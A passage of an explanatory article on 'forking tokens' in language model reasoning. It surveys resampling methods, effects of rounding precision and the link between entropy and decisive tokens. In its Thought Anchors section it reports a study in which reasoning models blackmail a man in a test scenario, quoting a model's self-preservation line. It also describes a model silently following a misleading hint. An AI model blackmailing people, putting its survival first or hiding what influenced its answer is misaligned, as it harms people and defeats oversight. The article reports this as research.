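On programming tasks, most of these differences in wording did not change whether the program was correct. Du and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. They compared text agreement between the two runs with outcome agreement, meaning that both runs were correct or both were incorrect.

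| Model and task | Same text | Same outcome | Accuracy (BF16 / FP16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, HumanEval | 32% | 100% | 0.6% / 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 26% | 97.6% | 50% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 18–25% | 81% | 27% / 28% |

The 100% agreement in the first row means little, because TinyLlama solved only one of the 164 problems and two wrong programs count as agreement. Qwen2.5-3B is more informative because it solved about half the problems. About 121 of its programs differed between the formats, but only 4 changed from incorrect to correct or the reverse.

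On GSM8K, switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether the same model answered correctly on 19 of 100 problems, or roughly a quarter of those where the text differed. The model got 9 problems right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores differed by one point, and comparing only the scores would miss the effect of the number format.

Du and colleagues did not establish why the two tasks differ so much. Several explanations are plausible, though none has direct experimental support:

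- Many different programs pass the same tests, and a changed comment or variable name has no effect on them. A mathematics problem has one correct number, and an error in an early step carries through to the end.
- Digits appeared among the flipped tokens about eight times as often as their overall frequency would predict. In a calculation, a different digit is rarely a harmless synonym.
- Qwen2.5-3B answered only 27% or 28% of the GSM8K problems correctly with the plain prompt in this test. It may have been close to the border between right and wrong on many of them.
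- The main experiments stopped each text after 256 tokens. A small difference in length could decide whether the model reached its final answer in time.

Another result suggests that mathematics alone is not the cause. Llama-3.2-3B, with the prompt format it was trained for and a limit of 512 tokens, solved 66% of the GSM8K problems, and its answers switched between correct and incorrect on only 2%. But the model, prompt, length limit and accuracy all differ in this comparison, so it can't show which of them matters.

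### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so an early flip can affect more text. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones under greedy decoding. They kept the number format fixed and varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size across 12 configurations.

In one case, a BF16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step was apparently enough to erase the lead "know" had.

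The largest variation appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, though that is fewer than three problems because the test has only 30. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens.

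On MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although the standard deviation in length was still about 2,770 tokens. More than 90% of its texts diverged somewhere between configurations, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change in opposite directions, as happened with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K.

The ordinary models varied much less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in length on the AIME. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models, which would make flips more common. Part of the difference in length may come from the output limits, because the ordinary models had to stop after 2,048 tokens.

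### When accumulated error becomes harmful

In the comparison of BF16 with FP16, the rounding error was about the same size at every step, so the margin determined where the texts diverged. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the error. They tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, and counted how often a model's answer differed from its answer in FP32.

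Compared with FP32, BF16 changed between 8% and 17% of the answers, depending on the model, and FP16 changed between 4% and 6%. Some of these changes may have been improvements. Zhu and colleagues say that the margin absorbs small errors, but that the share of changed answers rises sharply once the accumulated error is large enough. In their averages, the rise looks more gradual. For Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error just before the final layer was about 50 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, but the share of changed answers only halved, from 8.0% to 3.8%. Widely varying margins could explain this, since a smaller error can still flip the tokens with the narrowest margins.

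Du and colleagues estimate that the final layer causes about 98% of the disturbance in TinyLlama's logits, but Zhu and colleagues find that error grows from layer to layer, mainly because GPUs round intermediate results to 16 bits between operations. Zhu and colleagues' fix keeps extra digits through most of the network. It reduced changed answers to 0.1% or less but roughly doubled the time per token.

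The evidence for errors throughout the network is stronger than the evidence for errors mainly in the final layer. The 98% figure is based on a rough estimate, and in 29 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging cases the margin was too large to trigger the final-layer repair. But the two studies used different models and measures, and the final layer may well matter more in some models than others.

### Which forks rounding can reveal

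Rounding experiments show the effect of changing a token only where two tokens are almost equally probable. In the example about the British head of state, the 60% and 40% probabilities of the two years correspond to a margin of about 0.41, roughly 11 times the typical rounding difference in TinyLlama. Rounding would almost never flip that choice, even though the choice determines the answer.

The rates of outcome agreement above therefore apply to near-ties and may be quite different for other forks. Rounding also continues to differ between the two runs after the first flip, so a later near-tie may contribute to a different result. To isolate the effect of one token, an experimenter has to replace it deliberately and generate new continuations with everything else kept the same.

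## How are forking tokens found, and how common are they?

All the main methods for finding forks sample new continuations from many positions in a text and look for places where the outcome distribution changes sharply. But they define outcomes differently, test different alternatives and require changes of different sizes, so their estimates of how common forks are differ widely.

### Forking Paths Analysis

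Bigelow and colleagues developed the most general method, Forking Paths Analysis, and applied it to GPT-3.5. It starts from a base text, which the model writes by greedy decoding, and has four steps:

1. At each position in the base text, list up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
2. For each listed token, cut the base text just before the position, add the token and let the model finish the text 30 times.
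3. Extract the final answer from each continuation. A second language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, did this job.
4. Work out how often each answer occurs after each token.

The result for token $w$ at position $t$ is an outcome distribution, $o_{t,w}$. Weighting these distributions by the probabilities of the tokens gives the outcome distribution at the position as a whole:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}$$

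For the question about the British head of state, $o_t$ is the 40–60 split between the Queen and the King just before the model writes the year, and $o_{t,w}$ is the almost unanimous result after it writes either year.

If $w^*$ is the token in the base text, the position is a fork when some other token $w$ satisfies

$$p(w\mid x_{<t}) \ge 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad d(o_{t,w},\,o_{t,w^*}) > \epsilon$$

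Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. The threshold $\epsilon$ was 0.6 in the main results. With only two possible answers, the probability of each must change by more than 42 percentage points to exceed the threshold.

### Sudden changes along a text

If the model passed through a fork, $o_t$ should jump from one position to the next. To find these jumps, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into straight segments and estimates the number of breaks, or change points, between them. A slow drift becomes a sloping segment and does not count as a change point.

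The table shows the share of texts in which the model was at least 90% confident of one or more change points.

| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Keep track of which side of a coin faces up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
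| HotpotQA | Answer questions that require several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

Most of these percentages come from only 30 texts. The GSM8K figure is 8 texts out of 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The difference between GSM8K and MMLU could be chance, but CoinFlip and LastLetter differ by too much for chance to explain.

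Some change points are unsurprising because writing down an answer settles any remaining uncertainty about what it will be. In many LastLetter texts, the final answer stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 wrote it.

Earlier forks are more interesting. In one HotpotQA example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, at roughly 40%. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Nearly all continuations from "Mia" gave Mia Sara as the answer, whereas continuations from "Robin" led to a completely different distribution of answers.

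In one GSM8K problem, the fork was a punctuation mark. After "weekly consumption", GPT-3.5 could open a bracket or write "by". The most common final answer was $3,528 with the bracket and $504 with "by". The first is seven times the second, so one route may have multiplied by the days of the week once more than the other. The bracket only introduced information that the answer did not need. Both answers were wrong, and the correct one, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

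In GPT-3.5's answer to a physics question from MMLU, the fork occurs at a digit. The model had just written an equation that gives 8.9, the correct acceleration. It then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, and the base text continued with 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The outcome had been uncertain for most of the text before that digit.

The method requires generating about a million tokens for each base text, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. Bigelow and colleagues spent around $500 in total, and this cost is the main reason the samples are small.

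### The risk of leaving the base text

Change points reveal only the forks where the base text itself took a decisive turn. A text can also pass a fork without a visible jump if the model was always likely to take that branch. To include these cases, Bigelow and colleagues used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long patients live or machines keep running.

The hazard $h_t$ at position $t$ is the total probability of all tokens there that would shift the outcome distribution by more than the threshold. The survival rate is the probability that a model sampling its way along the base text never picks such a token. In the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference, Bigelow and colleagues print the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards, as they did in the preprint. Taken literally, this gives a survival rate of almost 100% for any long text, but the curves they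 plot fall as the text gets longer. The standard formula, which fits those curves, multiplies the probabilities of surviving each position:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

Suppose that at each of 500 tokens, a model has a 0.2% chance (the hazard) of picking a token that substantially changes the outcome distribution. The chance that it never picks one (the survival rate) is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it picks at least one is about 63%.

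The formula has the same form as LeCun's, but its hazard measures changes in the outcome distribution rather than errors. Each continuation runs to the final answer, so a mistake that the model usually corrects barely changes the outcome distribution and adds nothing to the hazard. A token that leads from a wrong answer to the correct one does add to the hazard.

In these experiments the hazard at any position was either zero or at least 5%, because the procedure excludes alternatives below that probability. An average of 0.2% over 500 tokens would therefore mean something like 20 positions with a hazard of 5% and 480 with none, which gives a survival rate of 36%.

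At the threshold of 0.6, the average survival rate at the end of the text ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA. It was 20% on CoinFlip, even though no CoinFlip text had a change point. Across all tasks, the number of change points in a text did not correlate with its survival rate.

The two measures can disagree because $o_t$ weights each alternative by its probability. Suppose an alternative has a probability of 5% and would change the chance of an answer by 50 points. When the model doesn't choose it, $o_t$ moves by only 2.5 points, which is too little to be detected as a change point. But if twenty positions each had such an alternative, the chance of surviving, meaning that the model chooses none of them, would be only 36%.

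### How much of the variation is noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. If the true probability is 50%, the answer's share of 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so neighbouring positions can appear to differ when the probability hasn't changed. The standard error falls to 3.5 points with 200 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000.

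Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis with more continuations and newer models. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 MMLU questions, with 200 continuations for each candidate token. They resampled at every token for the Llama model but only at every sentence for the reasoning model, whose texts are much longer. For two questions, they increased the number of continuations to 1,000.

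With 20 continuations, the outcome distribution seemed to jump throughout the text. With 1,000, it changed smoothly almost everywhere and sharply at only a few positions. The disagreement between separate samples also shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected if sampling chance were the only cause. Most of the small jumps seen with 20 continuations were therefore sampling noise, and the models were not sensitive to every token.

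The sharp forks remained, which supports the original hypothesis. The change points in GPT-3.5 are probably not all noise either, since Bigelow and colleagues found about as many with 10 or 20 continuations as with 30. Noise is a bigger problem for the survival rates, because they come from comparing single tokens with only 30 continuations each.

*Forking Fast* defines a fork as a position where the total variation distance between neighbouring outcome distributions exceeds a threshold. Judging by the paper's sample sizes, raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 reduces the number of questions with a fork by 40%, from 35 to 21. In one text from the reasoning model, the continuations stopped reaching any answer after the fork. The experiment cut continuations off after 1,536 tokens, so this kind of fork may depend on the length limit.

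The stretches between forks are smooth, so the analysis can use less computation. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues first locate the jumps, then pool the answers from neighbouring positions, but not across a jump. With pooling, 30 continuations at every fourth token were about as accurate overall as 100 without it. Pooling did not help at the largest forks, where the unpooled counts were slightly more accurate. With 30 continuations, widening the spacing between tested positions from 4 tokens to 16 more than doubled the average error near forks, because the analysis then largely missed the fork.

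This is a partial replication, because it has the same lead author as the original and covers only one kind of task and two 8-billion-parameter models. According to the paper, an AI agent named Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

### Pivotal Token Search

Microsoft used a cheaper search to produce training data for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call it Pivotal Token Search. It recognises only two outcomes, a correct final answer and an incorrect one. A token $x_t$ is pivotal if it changes the probability of success by at least some chosen amount:

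$$\big|\,p(\text{success}\mid x_{\le t}) - p(\text{success}\mid x_{<t})\,\big| \ge p_{\text{gap}}$$

One example is a solution that GPT-4o wrote to a competition mathematics problem, analyzed using 529 continuations after each token and a gap of 0.2. At the start, the model had a 31% chance of success. At one point it wrote "negative" (probability 31%) instead of "product" (66%), which turned a likely failure into a likely success. Later it wrote "a" (12%) instead of "b" (88%), which put the solution at risk again. Many other tokens were less probable than "negative" but made no comparable difference.

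Testing every token in this way is expensive, so the search works by subdivision:

1. Estimate the success rate before the first token of the text and after the last one.
2. If the two rates differ by less than the gap, stop.
3. If they differ by more, split the text into two parts and repeat the comparison for each part.
4. When a part consists of a single token and the difference is still large enough, record the token as pivotal.

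If a 512-token text has one pivotal token and the success rate changes nowhere else, repeated halving finds the token after about 11 estimates, while testing every position takes 513. But halving can miss forks. If one token raises the success rate by 40 points and a later one lowers it by 40, the rates at the two ends of the section are the same, so the search stops. In the GPT-4o solution, this could have hidden "negative" and "a" if both were in the same section. The search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success rate moves in nearly the same direction throughout the text.

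For training, Abdin and colleagues turned the pivotal tokens into preference pairs for DPO. The prompt in each pair is the question plus the solution up to the fork. Both answers are single tokens, and the preferred one raises the success rate while the rejected one lowers it. They used only questions whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding, and kept those that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens.

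Often neither token in a pair is a mistake. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply in one step. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. In a physics problem, the preferred token after "Given" was "the" and the rejected one was "that".

An ordinary DPO pair consists of two whole solutions. Abdin and colleagues argue that this makes the training signal noisy, because training also adjusts many tokens that had no effect on the result. If the GPT-4o solution were the preferred answer, training would even reinforce the harmful "a", and would do so strongly because that token had a low probability.

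Phi-4 went through SFT and then a round of DPO on about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from this search. A second round of DPO used whole answers that GPT-4o had judged. The table shows scores at each stage and for a version that skipped the first DPO round.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After pivotal-token DPO | Judged answers only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
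| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on pivotal tokens raised the MATH score by 3.4 points and training on judged answers alone raised it by 0.5, but the two rounds used different questions and different numbers of pairs. To show that the single-token format caused the improvement, Microsoft would have had to train another version on whole solutions to the same questions.

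### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked only at solutions that had gone wrong. They took 200 incorrect solutions, 100 each to problems from GSM8K and MATH, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. The model was the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. The critical token is the first one that meets two conditions:

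- None of the 64 continuations from this token reaches the correct answer.
- After every later token, fewer than 5% of continuations do, which means at most 3 of 64.

Such a token appeared in 199 of the 200 solutions. A wrong solution ends in a wrong answer, so its success rate has to reach zero somewhere, and both conditions would hold even if the rate had fallen by one percentage point per token. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly every wrong solution contains a sharp fork. A critical token is closer to a point of no return, though even that is uncertain, because 64 continuations will all fail about 7% of the time if the true success rate is 4%.

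A replacement experiment gives better evidence of sharp changes. Lin and colleagues barred the critical token and let the model pick another in its place and continue. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with a token such as "paid" greatly improved the success rate. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the experiment replaced tokens that had no successful continuations. But if the success rate had declined gradually, it would already have been close to zero just before the critical token, and replacing that token would not have raised it to 30%.

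Critical tokens often differed from the errors that human annotators had marked, as they did in 65 of the GSM8K solutions and 87 of the MATH solutions. In 56 of those MATH solutions, the critical token came before the marked error, so the model had almost no chance of reaching the correct answer even before it wrote anything the annotators considered wrong. In the other 31, it came after the error, so the model could still have reached the correct answer for a while after making the error. The critical tokens in GSM8K included 32 numbers, 18 function words and 15 punctuation marks, so a search restricted to numbers and operators would have missed many of them.

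Sampling 64 continuations after every token is impractical for a large training set. Lin and colleagues therefore trained two extra models, one on correct solutions and one on incorrect solutions, and compared the probabilities they gave to each token. They call this contrastive estimation:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^{+}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \beta\log P^{-}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log Z$$

Here $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities from the models trained on correct and incorrect solutions, $\beta$ controls how much the difference between the two models matters, and $Z$ makes the scores at each position add up to 1. A low score suggests a critical token. With $\beta = 1$, a token with a probability of 10% in the first model and 50% in the second has an unscaled score of 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% in both.

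For GSM8K, this took as little as 0.002% of the computation that sampling would have required. Lin and colleagues then used the scores to penalise tokens that were likely to be critical during DPO. They report better results than other versions of DPO on GSM8K and MATH500 for three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, the scores don't measure outcomes directly, and a token typical of wrong solutions may not be the cause of the failure. Abdin and colleagues see an advantage in their own search because it estimates the success rate directly.

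### Resampling whole sentences

Resampling at every token takes a lot of computation for the long texts of reasoning models. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at the start of each sentence instead. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they analysed one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

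To measure the importance of a sentence, they let the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. A new continuation often begins with much the same sentence in different words, and such a case shows little about the sentence's effect. They therefore used a separate program to compare meanings and kept only the continuations that began with a sufficiently different sentence. The importance of sentence $S$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers $A$:

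$$\text{importance}(S) = D\big(\,p(A\mid S\text{ replaced})\,\|\,p(A\mid S\text{ kept})\,\big)$$

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially answered 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The success rate fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model pursued the wrong answer. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate rose sharply.

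An older test, which interrupts the model after a sentence and makes it answer immediately, would have missed this. After sentence 13, the model had not yet done the conversion, so it still gave the wrong answer. By this test, sentences that carry out calculations seemed the most important. With full continuations, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had more influence than calculations, probably because a plan often determines which calculations follow.

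After an experimenter removes a sentence, the model may also write the same idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and they measured importance again using only texts without the idea.

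They applied this to four reasoning models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in a test scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. The outcome was whether the model did so. For each model they took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Under the original measure, which allowed a removed idea to return later in the text, all types of sentence had similar importance. Under the stricter one, which did not, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them and had an average importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.003 nats cannot change the probability of blackmail by more than 4 percentage points.

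Some changes of outcome don't depend on a single decisive sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 texts in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the text and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence, so the hint seems to have worked by slightly biasing many steps.

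### Why the counts cannot be compared

The methods would give different counts even for the same model and the same texts.

| Method | Possible outcomes | Alternatives | What counts as a fork | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change points | Any final answer | Tokens with at least 5% | A break in the curve, with 90% confidence | Greedy texts |
| Survival analysis | Any final answer | Tokens with at least 5% | Distance above 0.6 from the base token's outcomes | Greedy texts |
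| *Forking Fast* | A, B, C, D or other | Tokens with at least 5% | Distance above 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 between neighbouring positions | Greedy texts |
| Pivotal Token Search | Correct or incorrect | Any token the model samples | A change in the success rate, at least 0.2 in the GPT-4o example | Questions solved 20–80% of the time |
| Critical tokens | Correct or incorrect | Any token the model samples | No success in 64 attempts, and below 5% afterwards | Incorrect solutions |
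| *Thought Anchors* | Any final answer | Sentences with a different meaning | No threshold, only a score | Questions solved 25–75% of the time |

At a hypothetical position, one token has a probability of 95% and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, while another has a probability of 5% and leads to a correct answer 10% of the time. The success rate before the choice is 86%. Under survival analysis, the position is a fork because the distance between the two outcome distributions is 1.13. Pivotal Token Search with a gap of 0.2 flags the position only in a text that contains the unlikely token, which lowers the success rate by 76 points, because the likely token raises it by only 4. The unlikely token is still not critical under the definition of Lin and colleagues, because 10% of its continuations succeed.

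The choice of outcome can matter just as much. The bracket in the GSM8K problem is a fork in Forking Paths Analysis because it determines whether the answer is $3,528 or $504. Both answers are wrong, so a method that only distinguishes correct from incorrect answers would probably not identify the bracket as a fork.

All these methods take the alternatives from the model itself, which also affects the results. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other texts usually changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meaning that they sampled from the model at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. An experimenter who inserts arbitrary text may therefore underestimate how much the outcome can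 still change.

Several of the studies chose texts where forks were likely. If a model solves a question only half the time, something must separate the successes from the failures. The change-point figures come closest to a general rate because Bigelow and colleagues did not select questions by success rate. Averaged over the seven tasks, about 29% of GPT-3.5's texts had at least one sharp fork, and the shares for MMLU in *Forking Fast* are similar. None of the experiments includes a frontier model from 2026.

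Better estimates would require far more sampling. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence of a 4,208-token solution generates roughly 30 million tokens, and doing so at every token would generate about 29 times as many. Researchers who need to mark likely forks in thousands of texts therefore often use token entropy, which they can calculate without generating any continuations.

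## Are forking tokens the ones the model is unsure about?

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but entropy measures only how uncertain the model is about the next token. Whether a token is a fork depends on the results that follow from that choice.

### What entropy can reveal about a fork

If a model is split evenly between two synonyms, entropy is high but the choice doesn't affect the result. An unlikely token may lead to a different answer even where the model is almost certain to pick another one.

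There is still a mathematical link between the two. For each possible token $w$, take the KL divergence between the outcome distribution after it, $o_{t,w}$, and the outcome distribution just before the choice, $o_t$. The average of these effects, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is never larger than the token entropy $H_t$:

$$\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,D(o_{t,w}\,\|\,o_t) \le H_t$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the token and the result. The limit holds because learning which token the model picked can't give more information about the result than about the token itself. Entropy is therefore an upper limit on the average effect, which can be anywhere below it. The numbers in the following table are invented.

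| Choice between two tokens | Entropy (nats) | Average effect (nats) | Difference between the two tokens' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50, synonyms | 0.693 | 0 | None |
| 60–40, each token leads to its own answer | 0.673 | 0.673 | 100 points |
| 95–5, success rates of 90% and 10% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 80 points |
| 99.9–0.1, success rates of 90% and 10% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 80 points |

In the last row, the unlikely token is as harmful as in the row above, but it appears in only one run in 1,000. A long solution with 5,000 such positions would still contain about five of these tokens on average.

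### One token in five

Wang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.672 nats, the entropy that 20% of Qwen3-8B's tokens exceeded on competition mathematics. A fifth of those tokens therefore count as forks by definition, whether or not they affect the answer. A choice between two tokens exceeds the threshold only if the split is about 60–40 or closer. The invented choice between "2021" and "2024" just qualifies. At 70–30, its entropy would be 0.611 nats and it would not count as a fork, although the year would still determine the monarch.

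Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included words that mark a contrast ("wait", "however", "unless"), a cause or consequence ("because", "thus") or an assumption ("suppose", "assume", "given"). These look like places where an argument could change direction, but the list is based only on entropy and doesn't show whether the argument actually changes there.

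### The split-temperature test

Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by having Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME with one temperature at positions above the entropy threshold and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature and kept the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced the scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better scores than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

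This is good evidence that the high-entropy choices matter as a group. But the same change of temperature affects high-entropy choices far more than low-entropy ones. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 choice becomes 69–31, which changes about 9 draws in 100, while a 99.9–0.1 choice becomes 99.9999–0.0001, which changes only about 1 in 1,000. About half of all positions are at least this certain, so lowering the temperature there would do very little even if all of them were decisive.

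Raising the temperature to 2 has the opposite effect. The unlikely token's probability rises from 0.1% to about 3%, so a solution with 5,000 such positions would contain about 150 unlikely tokens instead of 5. With that many, it is not surprising that the text becomes nonsense. This shows that low-entropy positions matter a great deal to the result and that the model seldom gets them wrong at ordinary temperatures.

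The experiment is weak evidence about individual tokens, because it changes thousands of positions at once. The scores could look the same if only one high-entropy token in ten determined the answer and the other nine were choices between synonyms. A low temperature can also make a model repeat itself, as GPT-2 did under greedy decoding, and this repetition might lower the scores even if there were no forks. Wang and colleagues found further support when they trained models on only the high-entropy tokens, but that result is about which tokens a model learns from.

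### How many uncertain choices change the result?

Probably only a minority of the tokens the model is unsure about are forking tokens. A balanced choice between tokens that lead to different answers would make the outcome distribution jump, and in *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues found jumps at only a few positions. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and one makes a certain answer 60 percentage points more likely than the other does, that answer's probability moves by 30 points as soon as the model picks either. If every fifth token were such a choice, the distribution would jump constantly. The comparison is rough, because the one-in-five figure comes from a different model and task.

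*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It identifies planning tokens by their function in the text and compares them with the 30% of tokens that have the highest entropy. Most planning tokens are in this high-entropy group, but fewer than 10% of the group are planning tokens. Many of the others reflect only variation in phrasing. Planning is only a proxy for influence, but a reasonable one, since Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences affected the final answer more than calculations did.

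The effect of an uncertain token also depends on its position in the response. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that entropy is highest near the beginning and the end of a response. Replacing high-entropy tokens early in the response changed the results considerably, but replacing late ones had very little effect on accuracy. By then the reasoning has usually determined the answer, and the remaining uncertainty may only be about how to present it.

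There is some evidence that high entropy marks decisive points. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that answers questions about videos over several turns, selecting which part to watch or listen to at each turn. They used another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to pick the most decisive turn in each successful run. In 79.2% of cases, that turn's average token entropy was above the average for the run, compared with perhaps half if entropy were irrelevant. However, the picks were based only on the text of the turns, and nobody resampled them, so a turn that merely looked like a change of plan could count as decisive.

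### Forks at unlikely tokens

A search based on entropy can also miss forks. In the GPT-4o solution that Microsoft analysed for Phi-4, the choice between the harmful "a" (12%) and "b" (88%) has an entropy of about 0.37 nats, well below the threshold Wang and colleagues used to select the most uncertain fifth of tokens. The choice between "negative" and "product" has an entropy of about 0.74 nats and would pass. The threshold comes from another model, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how such a search could find one pivotal token and miss another in the same solution.

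Looking for improbable tokens would not reliably find the forking tokens either, because many improbable tokens in the GPT-4o solution had no comparable effect. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems, its most likely first token had an average probability of 65.3% and the twentieth most likely about 0.001%. Yet solutions were correct almost equally often whichever of the top 20 tokens they began with. Even unusual openings such as "Convert" and "Initially" led to the right answer. The first token may matter unusually little in school mathematics, because a solution can start in many ways before the model has to choose a calculation.

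### The missing comparison

The obvious test is to measure entropy and the resampled effect at every token of the same texts and calculate their correlation. No published study seems to do this, although one would be easy to miss in such a large literature.

Pang and colleagues look for forks at the positions with the highest entropy. They replace the token at each position with other likely tokens, generate several continuations from each replacement, and count how many end in a different answer. A position counts as a fork if that share exceeds a threshold for any of the replacements. The method never tests low-entropy positions, so it can't show how many forks occur there.

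Forking Paths Analysis has a similar gap because its 5% cut-off means it tests no alternative tokens at positions where one token has more than 95% probability. The searches for pivotal and critical tokens include such positions, but they test only the token already in the text.

Tokens can also be hidden instead of replaced. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) masks each token in a finished solution and measures how much the model's prediction of the answer changes. It shows a map of the important tokens next to a map of entropy for the same solution. Unlike resampling, masking leaves the rest of the text the same, so it can miss a token's effect on what the model wrote next. If a model has written "2021" and then "Queen Elizabeth", hiding the year may hardly change the predicted answer because the name is still there,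 even though the year determined which name the model wrote.

High correlations between entropy and things other than the result are easier to find. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed it, measured on 2,048 tokens of mathematics.

### Which words are forks?

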